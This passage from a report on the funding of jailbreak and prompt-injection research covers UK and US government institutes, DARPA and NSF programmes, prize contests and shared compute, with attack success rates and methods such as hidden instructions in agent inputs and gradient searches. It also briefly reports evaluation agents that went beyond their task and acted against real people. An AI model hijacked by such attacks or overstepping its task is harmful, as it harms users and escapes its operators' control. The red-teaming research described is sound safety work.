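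The institute has since worked with Gray Swan to study attacks by people, using data from a public contest it sponsored. It compared each model's score on a difficult science test with how often the contestants' attacks succeeded. Test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concluded that robustness depended mostly on how much effort a company had put into its defences.

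### From "Safety" to "Security"

The UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it announced a new team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

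Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". This seems broadly right for jailbreak research, since the institute had published jailbreak results nine months earlier and had released AgentHarm under its old name. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. However, the criminal misuse team added a new subject and gave the institute another reason to test safeguards.

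The institute still funded misalignment research after its change of name. Three weeks after the change, it opened the Challenge Fund, which covered both misuse and misalignment. Five months after the change, it launched the Alignment Project, which grew to more than five times the size of the Challenge Fund. Much of the Alignment Project's money came from partners, but an institute interested only in crime would have had little reason to run it.

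There is also no sign that the new name brought a larger budget at first. DSIT's published plan begins in 2025/26, after the name change, and shows spending falling the following year. The £120 million increase came 20 months after the change, when ministers were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

### Testing by permission

The institute doesn't depend on AI companies for its budget, but it needs them to give it early access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to require this access, and argue that the access is under threat. A company that dislikes the institute's findings could withhold its next model until release, leaving the institute to test the public version.

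In August 2026 the institute reported that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring. By October 1 it could resume most of its evaluation work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The paused evaluations tested capabilities, and the institute did not announce a similar pause in jailbreak testing.

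Later that month, ministers confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's expertise to other countries and said that it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, but he announced no new power to make them hand over their models.

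## What did US agencies and other governments pay for?

US agencies funded research on attacking language models mostly through broader grants for AI robustness and security, so the exact amount that went to jailbreak research is unknown. The American counterpart of the UK institute has a budget of about $10 million a year and uses its own staff for red teaming. A newer programme, AI Forge, offers universities up to $1.5 million per project, but its website lists no active projects yet. Other governments have mainly paid for tests and guidance.

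### Defence money from before ChatGPT

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. Researchers kept publishing defences that stopped one attack but failed against the next, and DARPA wanted ones that worked against many. In 2020 Intel and Georgia Tech began a four-year GARD project on systems that recognise objects in images and video. Other teams wrote free software for testing defences, which DARPA handed to the Pentagon's AI office in 2024.

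GARD probably cost tens of millions of dollars, but little of that could have paid for work on chatbots, which became popular when the programme was more than half over. Some of the money did fund chatbot research, at laboratories that had switched to the subject. In 2023 Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland tested simple defences for chatbots against adversarial suffixes, and found that a filter for unnatural-looking text worked well against them. The group listed several funders, including GARD and Open Philanthropy, so the paper can't be attributed to any one of them.

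DARPA's next programme in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), began in 2025. It pays for a red team that attacks the AI in military air and ground vehicles, for example by tampering with training data or placing misleading patterns on objects. Although this is red teaming, the targets are mostly not language models, so SABER's budget does not belong in a total for jailbreak research.

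The armed services also give universities large, flexible grants. In 2023 the Pentagon awarded $220 million to 31 teams through its Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative. The average award was $7.1 million, normally spread over five years, which is more than the $5.3 million total that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures awarded to the 11 robustness projects listed earlier. Few of these teams study language models, but a professor with five years of funding can take up a new problem without applying for another grant. The 2023 paper on adversarial suffixes acknowledges support from DARPA, the Air Force and the Army.

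IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, runs a programme called BENGAL that pays for ways to detect and reduce weaknesses in language models, including leaks of sensitive information. This work overlaps with attack research, but BENGAL also covers bias and invented facts, which can occur without an attacker.

### The National Science Foundation's safety programme

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of basic research at American universities, opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023. The NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years. Some of that money was to come from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, so it may also appear in their own grant lists.

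The first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. Most projects studied robots, vehicles and other systems that must stay within safe limits while they learn. A Harvard project on the theory of generative AI safety was closer to language models, but it wasn't specifically about jailbreaks. The NSF wanted researchers to show that a whole system was safe, including in conditions its designers hadn't foreseen, so a proposal only to find another way to break a chatbot would have been weak.

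Jailbreak researchers could also use ordinary NSF grants for computer security and machine learning. These are harder to trace because a grant's title may describe a plan the professor wrote years before chatbots became popular.

### A testing centre with three names

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *AI Safety Institute* page describes the center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", but FedScoop judged that its main role was more or less the same.

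By October 2026, the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it still has that name. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the centre studies only systems smarter than people.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. It also looks for security flaws and hidden behaviour in rival countries' models, helps write security guidelines, and defends American companies against what it considers unnecessary foreign regulation. Its remit doesn't include a grant programme, so university groups need other funding for jailbreak papers.

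Congress provided at least $55 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026, including "up to" $10 million for the centre, according to the budget language quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The $10 million is a maximum, but in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress describe it as already allocated and ask for NIST's AI work to be fully funded.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's. If each employee costs $250,000, which is a guess, the centre's $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers or contractors. Budget slides from NIST (2026) show a $17 million increase for AI in fiscal 2027, which Congress was still considering. Even if the centre got the whole increase, its $27 million budget would be less than a third of the UK institute's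 for 2025/26.

### What the centre found by attacking models

The centre's best-known attack research concerns agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection against an AI agent. The work started with AgentDojo, an ETH Zurich benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work while reading emails and files that may contain hostile instructions. The US staff adapted the benchmark, adding more serious attacks such as stealing data in bulk and making the agent run malicious code, and released their version for other researchers as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*.

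According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, this was part of a joint red-teaming exercise with UK AISI. The two institutes wrote new attacks for the model they were testing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best attack already in the benchmark. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, concludes that testers must keep adapting their attacks. It also reports that repeating the attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

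A developer could therefore get a good score on a fixed benchmark and still sell an agent that a determined attacker can hijack. Running the old attacks is cheap, but most of the useful information came from paying skilled people to write new ones.

| Result published | System tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Publicly known jailbreaks usually got past the built-in safeguards |
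| January 2025 | Agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | New hijacking attacks succeeded 81% of the time |
| September 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Combined flaws let an attacker take control in about half of attempts |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | After a common jailbreak, it complied with 94% of openly malicious requests |

OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day of hearing about them, which shows a practical advantage of voluntary testing.

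The DeepSeek evaluation had a more political purpose. The American models in the comparison complied with only 8% of the malicious requests. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models. CAISI has since cited the evaluation as evidence that DeepSeek's models are more vulnerable to hijacking.

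The gap is large enough that DeepSeek's safeguards were probably much weaker. But the centre ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own servers, while companies can add filters to closed models that they serve themselves. So the comparison is a good guide for a business choosing what to install, but it is a less reliable measure of how well each company trained its model to refuse. The centre also has an official duty to promote American technology, so it would be useful for other laboratories to repeat its tests of Chinese models. They can repeat the DeepSeek tests because the company publishes its weights.

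The centre later assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

### Fewer published results

By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. ABC News also reported that the centre had lost two directors that year, the first within days of being hired, and that the head of NIST was filling in as director. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

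The White House has become more involved. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by *The Information* that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report to a White House office informally.

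Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Supporters of the change think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither side has yet identified a jailbreak result that the White House altered. But if the centre doesn't publish its results, outsiders can't check for such changes, and other researchers can't use work that taxpayers have already paid for.

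### AI Forge

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for DARPA, the NSF and the centre to develop technology for interpretability (understanding how a model produces its answers), control (keeping a model within its operators' intentions) and adversarial robustness. This led to AI Forge, the first large US research programme to name adversarial robustness as a main theme since chatbots became popular.

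NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge on June 1, 2026. DARPA's request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), describes university projects that cost "$750K to $3M or higher" and last up to a year, with several awards annually. Universities had three weeks to describe their expertise. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* encouraged them to respond. It was posted on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worry about misalignment.

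The research guide, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), sets five robustness challenges. Only some of them would suit a jailbreak researcher.

| Challenge | Threat | Fit with jailbreak research |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised training data | Someone plants examples that create hidden bad behaviour | Poor |
| Adaptive adversaries | An attacker, possibly another AI, probes a system repeatedly and learns from its replies | Good |
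| Groups of agents | A hijacked agent deceives the others | Partial |
| Continual learning | An attacker corrupts a model that keeps learning while in use | Poor |
| Credible benchmarks | Existing tests don't reflect real attacks | Good |

DARPA emphasizes defence. To counter adaptive adversaries, it wants systems that detect probing and respond in ways that make the attack harder, while remaining useful to honest users. A team would need to build strong attacks to test such a system, but a proposal that offered only attacks would not meet DARPA's goal. The control theme also includes red teaming for deception and changing goals, which treats the model itself as the adversary.

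DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that private companies neglect these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. That is convincing for a military model that must keep learning during a battle, but less so for jailbreaks and prompt injection, since AI companies already pay bounties for them and customers won't trust an agent that strangers can hijack. Eight leading AI companies attended the January 2026 workshop that helped choose the challenges. They had an interest in getting public money spent on problems they share, though the government may get good value if the results are open to everyone.

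### What has happened since the launch

DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to the request for information. *About AI Forge*, on the programme website run by the contractor GovSignals, lists 129 participating institutions, including Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Maryland. The nonprofit Riverside Research handles applications and contracts, and a governing council picks the winners after a pitch day.

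The first call limited each project to $1.5 million, half the upper figure in DARPA's announcement. That has to cover salaries and university overhead, but the programme supplies computing separately. The limit is still about 23 times the estimated cost of the two-student jailbreak paper. GovSignals lists no open challenges, so the first call has probably closed. It also lists no active projects or published results, so it isn't yet clear what the programme has funded.

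If AI Forge makes six awards a year (a guess), each for the maximum amount, and divides them equally among its themes, robustness will receive $3 million a year. That is more than four times the $666,000 in Open Philanthropy grants identified earlier, although some of the $3 million will pay for defences against corrupted data.

Several rules narrow the field:

- Each university may submit one proposal per call, on one challenge, so its jailbreak researchers must compete with colleagues in interpretability and control before they apply.
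- The lead researcher must spend at least a fifth of their time on the project.
- Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project, and foreign members of the team need approval before the pitch stage.
- Teams are expected to release their results under a permissive open-source licence.

The nationality rules are awkward for this field because many of its doctoral students at American universities come from abroad. The programme also bars foreign universities from being lead applicants, including ETH Zurich and Oxford, two of the groups that philanthropists have paid most often for attack research. Unsuccessful applicants can try again, as the programme expects to issue a new call about every six months.

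### Singapore, Japan, Canada and the European Union

Singapore's government ran a red-teaming challenge in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI. Participants from nine Asian countries tried to get four language models to produce biased answers, including in their own languages. Ordinary questions were often enough, so the red teaming mostly didn't involve jailbreaking. The challenge tested for biases that English-speaking laboratories tend to miss, since testers may not recognise a stereotype that is offensive in another country.

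Singapore also worked with Japan and other countries on a test of two models in ten languages, published in 2025. The test covered five subjects, including jailbreaks. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. The governments contributed staff and translations, so the cost is hard to separate from that of running their AI safety institutes. Japan's institute published a red-teaming guide in 2024 for organisations that want to test their own systems.

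In November 2024, Canada announced C$50 million (about US$36 million) over five years for an AI safety institute. Part of the money goes to university researchers through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, in grants that started at about C$100,000 for a year. One such grant would more than cover the two-student paper. The early projects covered subjects from misinformation to alignment, but jailbreaks were not a priority.

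The European Union has funded AI security research more directly. Its ELSA network, which began in 2022 with about €7.5 million, connects universities and companies working on safe and secure AI. The German research centre CISPA leads the network, and CISPA researchers helped describe prompt injection through web pages in early 2023. ELSA also covers privacy and human oversight, so only part of its budget counts as funding for attack research.

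In 2025 the European Commission sought contractors for about €9 million of technical help in enforcing its AI law. The work covers risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI. Contractors may have to attack a model's safeguards to find out how serious those risks are. But the Commission is paying for evidence it can use as a regulator, so a new jailbreak is useful to it only if the jailbreak reveals a risk the developer should have dealt with.

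## What did prize contests buy?

Prize contests bought large collections of attacks cheaply, because most of the people who supplied them earned nothing. In the biggest contest with published results, held in 2025, the prizes came to about 10 cents per attempt and $2.77 per successful attack. The AI companies and government institutes behind such contests usually got much more of the data than the public did.

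### How a purse becomes data

The organiser collects prize money from sponsors, writes a set of tasks, and opens a website where anyone can attack a model. Software must be able to check whether each attempt succeeded, since nobody can read hundreds of thousands of them. Participants quickly learn whether an attempt worked and try again, while the website records what they typed. When the contest ends, the organiser pays the winners and decides how much of the record to publish.

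HackAPrompt, held in 2023, avoided dangerous material. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes ten challenges in which participants had to make a model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. The score for a solved challenge was its difficulty, from 1 to 10, multiplied by the difference between 10,000 and the prompt's length in tokens. The organisers doubled the score for attacks on ChatGPT. A 500-token attack on ChatGPT at difficulty 3 therefore scored 2 × 3 × 9,500, or 57,000. Those 500 tokens reduced the score by 5%, so solving another challenge mattered much more than writing a short prompt.

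In the first HackAPrompt contest, more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts and solved nine of the ten challenges within days. The prizes were worth $37,500, of which only $16,500 was cash and most of the rest was credit for the sponsors' products. Schulhoff and colleagues published the prompts, which was easy to justify because the attacks produced nothing harmful. HackAPrompt 2.0 offered more than $100,000 in 2025.

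Microsoft spent less on LLMail-Inject, in which participants sent emails with hidden instructions to a simulated email assistant. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge* (2025) reports that the contest drew 370,724 submissions from 621 people with a $10,000 prize pool. Teams earned bonus points for solving a level early or solving one that few others had, which encouraged them to work on the hard levels. Microsoft and its partners released the data with the paper *LLMail-Inject* (2025).

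### Conference contests and foundation prizes

Contests don't always need cash prizes to attract participants. At the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, 2,244 people attacked models from eight AI developers in 50-minute sessions. The White House supported the contest, and the winners got graphics processors. It produced about 17,000 conversations on 21 tasks, but it was only partly attack research because some of the tasks were about factual errors and bias.

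In 2024, ETH Zurich researchers ran a capture-the-flag contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. Teams first wrote defences to stop a model revealing a secret, then attacked each other's. Attackers got past every defence at least once, and the organisers published more than 137,000 conversations. Because the teams wrote the defences, the contest tested many more defences than its organisers could have built.

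Two contests at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, each offered $30,000 in prizes. The 2023 contest had one track for automated attacks on chat models and another for finding triggers planted in a model. The 2024 contest covered jailbreaks and planted triggers, including triggers in agents. Open Philanthropy gave $30,000 for prizes through Virtue AI, a security start-up whose co-founder Bo Li helped organise the 2024 contest. This money probably funded that contest's prizes, since the amounts match.

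Open Philanthropy's known prize money totals $50,000, including $20,000 for a Berkeley hackathon. That is less than a third of the prize money for the 2025 agent challenge described below.

### Paying teams in advance, or afterwards

Before awarding any prizes, Amazon gave $250,000 and computing credits to each of the ten university teams in its first Nova AI Challenge, which ended in 2025. Five teams built coding assistants meant to refuse malicious requests and write secure code, and the other five built automated systems to attack them. The two winning teams each received another $250,000, and the two runners-up each received $100,000.

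Amazon's cash came to $3.2 million, more than ten times the largest purse Gray Swan has offered. Half the teams worked on defence, so roughly $1.6 million paid for research on attacks. Amazon's funding was much closer to a grant programme than to an open contest, because students could count on the money while they did the research.

SafeBench, run by the Center for AI Safety with money from Schmidt Sciences, rewarded finished benchmarks. It awarded $250,000 in 2025, in three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. AgentDojo, ETH Zurich's test of prompt injection, won $50,000, and JailBreakV, a jailbreak benchmark for models that read images, won $20,000. Such prizes can encourage researchers to build more benchmarks, but they need other funding to build the one they enter.

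### The 2025 agent challenge

Gray Swan, the company that helped create AgentHarm, has run most of the large contests since 2024 on a website called the Arena. The Arena began in September 2024 with a $40,000 contest to jailbreak chatbots. Chief executive Matt Fredrikson recalls in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that the weakest models were broken within minutes, while clever participants could usually break the strongest within about a day.

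The agent challenge ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. UK AISI was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the co-sponsors. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated situations, either by chatting with the agent or by hiding instructions in material it read. In one situation, they had to make a medical clerk's assistant reveal another patient's records. The models' names were hidden so that participants couldn't single out a company they disliked.

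AI judges made the first decision on each submission. Staff at UK AISI reviewed the appeals, and the US institute joined as a co-judge. This gave the results some independence from the companies, although UK AISI also paid for the contest.

Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* sets out several ways to earn money:

- The 100 people with the most successes shared $45,000. Repeating a success against the same model in the same situation earned no extra points.
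- Three pots of $15,000 covered different weeks, and everyone who succeeded in those weeks got a share in proportion to their successes.
- Another $25,800 went on bonuses of $300 for being the first to achieve particular results.

Participants needed at least $100 in winnings to be paid. Smaller amounts carried over to later contests, which gave people a reason to come back.

Nearly 2,000 people took part, but only 161 won money, according to Gray Swan (2025). The ten highest-ranked participants won about $53,700 of the $171,800 in prize money, or 31%. The top five each had 924 successes. That equals 44 situations multiplied by 21 models, so they had probably reached the maximum and were competing only on speed.

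Every model failed many times. Participants succeeded in 1.47% of conversations with the most robust model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 6.49% with the least robust, Llama 3.3 70B. Hidden instructions worked almost five times as often as direct requests. Developers have since replaced these models, but the contest showed that hidden instructions were the more serious weakness in agents at the time.

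### What each attack cost

The challenge produced about 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes. The prize money came to 9.5 cents per attempt and $2.77 per success. The same calculation for other contests gives a rough comparison. The figures for Pangea, a security company, come from its *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025).

| Contest | Purse | Attempts | Prize money per attempt | Prize money per success |
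|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | $37,500 | 601,757 | 6.2 cents | $0.48 |
| LLMail-Inject, 2024–25 | $10,000 | 370,724 | 2.7 cents | Not available |
| Pangea, March 2025 | $10,000 | About 330,000 | 3.0 cents | Not available |
| Agent challenge, spring 2025 | $171,800 | About 1,800,000 | 9.5 cents | $2.77 |
| Indirect prompt injection, late 2025 | $40,000 | 271,588 | 14.7 cents | $4.63 |

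Successful attacks became more expensive, but the contests also set harder tasks. A HackAPrompt participant had to make a model print a phrase, while an attacker in late 2025 had to make an agent do real damage and hide it from the user. The table therefore can't show how much of the increase was due to better safeguards.

Prize money was only part of the cost. Gray Swan's staff built the 44 situations and the website, and UK AISI's staff judged appeals. Someone also paid for the models' replies. If each attempt used as many tokens as an exchange in the two-student budget, the 1.8 million attempts would cost about $40,000 at GPT-6 Sol's prices. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, they would cost about $198,000, which is more than the total prize money.

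The largest omission is the participants' time, which Gray Swan hasn't reported. In Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge, people spent an average of about 11 hours each. If 2,000 participants averaged the same, they would have worked about 22,000 hours for roughly $8 an hour. Paying them at the rate estimated earlier for the Santa Cruz students would have cost around $620,000. Adding the lower estimate for the cost of the models' replies brings the total to nearly $11 per success, excluding staff costs.

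### Many successes, fewer ideas

A low price per successful attack is less impressive if many of the attacks are copies. To make a benchmark from the agent challenge, the researchers applied a stricter AI judge and kept at most five attacks for each combination of model and situation. This left 4,700 attacks, at about $37 in prize money each.

An experiment with automated attack tools suggests that training on reworded copies of the same attacks can harm a defence. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that researchers attacked a small model with two tools, then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks. The model trained on one tool's 7,132 attacks was easier to hijack than the model trained on the other's 4,282, failing in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks compared with 11. The researchers think the tool that found more attacks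 mostly reworded a few tricks.

The test was small, though the same pattern appeared in three of its four set-ups. People may also vary their attacks more than software does. Still, Gray Swan's next big contest had the same problem. One participant supplied 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 situations. Organisers can reduce such repetition by paying for novelty, as Microsoft did with its bonus for rarely solved levels.

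### The prompt injection contests

Gray Swan's contest in late 2025 dealt only with hidden instructions, or indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 situations from the contest, such as an assistant sorting a user's emails. In most of them, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge checked whether its reply gave the attack away.

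The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against each of the 13 models. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues point out that real attackers would find success harder, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

The attacks that beat the strongest target were the most valuable because they also worked on other models. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A sponsor looking for attacks that work on many models should therefore pay more for breaking robust ones, even though it will get fewer attacks.

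Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026. On October 20 it launched a much bigger one, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models. Kahn reports that Gray Swan planned to release new tasks each week until November 2. A human must supervise every AI agent used in the Arena, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent is banned.

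Gray Swan had published no results from the October contest by early December. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says the new Beam model is taking part but gives no success rate or number of participants, so the cost of an attack in this contest is unknown. If the prize money per success is the same as in late 2025, the purse will buy about 65,000 successes. It may buy far fewer, because the targets are newer models running in the software that companies sell.

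Other organisers have also raised their prizes:

- Hack The Box, a company that trains security professionals, supplied $100,000 in cash and prizes for a Gray Swan contest in late 2025, according to Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*. Participants used coding agents to break into computer networks, so it tested hacking as well as safeguards.
- The security company CrowdStrike announced a $100,000 contest in August 2026, in CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026).
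- OpenAI, Google and the engineers' association IEEE offered $240,000 for programs that find attacks on agents automatically, according to pilkwangkim, in *AI Agent Security Part 1 The Replay Benchmark and Trajectory Search EDA*.

### Who gets the attacks

Sponsors of the spring 2025 challenge received the complete set of attacks, which they could use to test their next models. The organisers planned to run the resulting benchmark as a private leaderboard, so that developers couldn't train against known attacks and criminals couldn't copy them. Seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous at their developers' request, so customers couldn't use the results to compare those models.

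Gray Swan divided the data more carefully after the first prompt injection contest:

| Recipient | What it received |
|---|---|
| UK AISI and the US centre | All the data |
| AI companies that took part | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| The public | The testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen |

Gray Swan published 95 attacks, about 1% of the successes, and chose them because they had failed against every closed model. Other researchers can ask the company to run the full benchmark for them. This is a reasonable way to handle attacks that still work on products in use, but it leaves university groups dependent on Gray Swan. HackAPrompt and LLMail-Inject were more useful to outsiders because anyone can download their data.

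The US centre, CAISI, mainly wanted the contest data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the centre will use the data to improve its own tests. With a budget of about $10 million, the centre would struggle to hire hundreds of attackers itself.

Gray Swan also benefits from the contests. It sells an automated attacker called Shade, which it trains partly on techniques from the Arena. Reflection hired Gray Swan to test Beam with Shade before release.

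### A contest that tested defences

Contest data can also answer a research question directly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection would survive attackers who adapted to them. They used automated methods and an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of known attacks succeeded in none. The humans found 265 successful attacks on a defence that marks which text to trust and 178 on one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Automated searches also beat those two defences more than 95% of the time, so breaking them didn't require people. But an automated attack may fail because it is weak, and the contest guarded against mistaking that failure for evidence of a strong defence.

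The prize money was less than an eighth of the agent challenge's, and it bought Nasr and colleagues strong evidence that tests in earlier papers had been too easy. The agent challenge produced far more attacks, but much of their value depended on what the sponsors later did with them.

### New researchers, or data for the sponsors?

Contests have brought some people into the field. Four HackAPrompt winners became co-authors of the paper about the contest. The top performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a research grant would probably never have reached. The ten highest-ranked people in the 2025 agent challenge won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, says Gray Swan has hired or contracted more than fourteen Arena winners. This recruitment is useful, but it is small compared with the nearly 2,000 people who entered the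 2025 challenge alone, and much of it was for Gray Swan itself.

Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The Arena's online community has about 15,000 members. Fredrikson said that number hasn't fallen, but would have without a lot of work by Gray Swan.

The published attendance figures don't settle whether Fredrikson is right. Participation fell from nearly 2,000 in spring 2025 to 464 late that year, but the purse fell just as steeply, and both contests offered about $86 per participant. Fewer people may have entered because there was less to win. Gray Swan also benefits commercially from the idea that good attackers are scarce, because it sells access to them. The October 2026 contest had a much larger purse, so it will be a better test if Gray Swan publishes the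 number of participants.

Gray Swan is now trying to train newcomers. The redesigned Arena has certificates, a route into paid testing work, and beginner challenges that stay open between contests. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

AI companies may come to need these people less. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) calls existing approaches to red teaming impossible to scale and introduces a model trained to attack other models. OpenAI co-sponsored the 2025 agent challenge but is not among the four sponsors of the October 2026 contest. Its absence may be unrelated to GPT-Red, but contests have mostly supplied data to their sponsors, so a sponsor that can generate good attacks itself has less reason to pay for a public contest.

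## Who provided computing power and shared tools?

Attack researchers could get free computing time from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit; from public supercomputers; and from foundations that offered it alongside grants. The CAIS cluster is the best documented of these sources, and its computing time is worth roughly $3 million a year. If attack research used a quarter of that time, the contribution was worth more each year than all the Open Philanthropy attack grants identified earlier. CAIS also wrote HarmBench, one of the free test suites that many jailbreak papers use.

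### Why some attacks need processors

A researcher who attacks a closed model needs only an account and credits, because the model runs on the provider's machines. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) had one model keep rewriting a forbidden request until another complied. Against Vicuna, a small open-weight model, each jailbreak took an average of 34 seconds and cost 2.6 cents in queries. The gradient search they compared it with took 1.8 hours per jailbreak on an Nvidia A100 processor. At those rates, their 100 test requests would take about 180 processor-hours with the gradient search, while the queries for their own method would cost less than $3.

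Gradient searches are slow because they try many variants. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues tested a version in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) that scores 128 altered prompts at each step and computes a gradient, which they count as three more passes through the model. With prompts of about 100 tokens, the model processes the equivalent of 13,100 tokens per step, while a typical reply in the study was about 250 tokens long. Testing one model on 200 requests took 3 to 10 processor-hours with gradient search and 0.5 to 1 with either of two simpler methods.

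Ten hours cost about $30 at the H100 price in the two-student budget, so a single run is affordable. But Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated every run ten times, and bigger models cost more. A gradient search needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half the requests with a 7-billion-weight model as with a 0.5-billion-weight one, mostly because the larger model has 14 times as many weights.

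Memory is another constraint. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 A100s just to load. Anyone testing a new training-based defence must also retrain the model before attacking it again.

More computing power doesn't guarantee a better attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried both ready-made prompt templates and gradient search on nine models, and the templates did at least as well on all nine. However, they stopped the search after ten steps, while Chao and colleagues allowed 500. Even with 500 steps, gradient search jailbroke Llama 2 on only 2% of requests.

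### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

CAIS opened its cluster to researchers in February 2023. It has 256 A100s and staff to help people use them. CAIS rents the processors from Oracle, according to *Center for AI Safety*, a case study by WEKA, which supplies the cluster's storage software. In the case study, Steven Basart of CAIS argues that sharing one cluster is better than having each researcher spend millions. This argument applies better to groups that retrain large models than to the typical jailbreak paper, which needs far less money. The processors in the two-student budget cost less than $6,000.

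By November 2023, about 200 people were using the cluster for 63 projects and had produced 32 papers, according to the Center for AI Safety (2023). In a survey, 70% of the laboratories that responded said their project would have been impossible at its current scale without the cluster. They had a reason to praise a free resource, but their use of it supports their answer. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) reports totals of about 350 researchers and 109 papers at the end of 2024.

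CAIS doesn't sort these papers by topic. It describes eight of them in its introduction to the cluster and names four others in its 2024 review. Three of the twelve are clearly attack research:

- the 2023 paper on adversarial suffixes
- a study that used a few hundred dollars of retraining to remove Llama 2's safeguards
- a paper on strengthening gradient-based jailbreaks

A fourth paper tests latent adversarial training as a defence. If a quarter of all 109 papers were attack research, that would be about 27 papers. The real share could well be lower, because CAIS chose these examples to promote the cluster, and jailbreaks attract attention.

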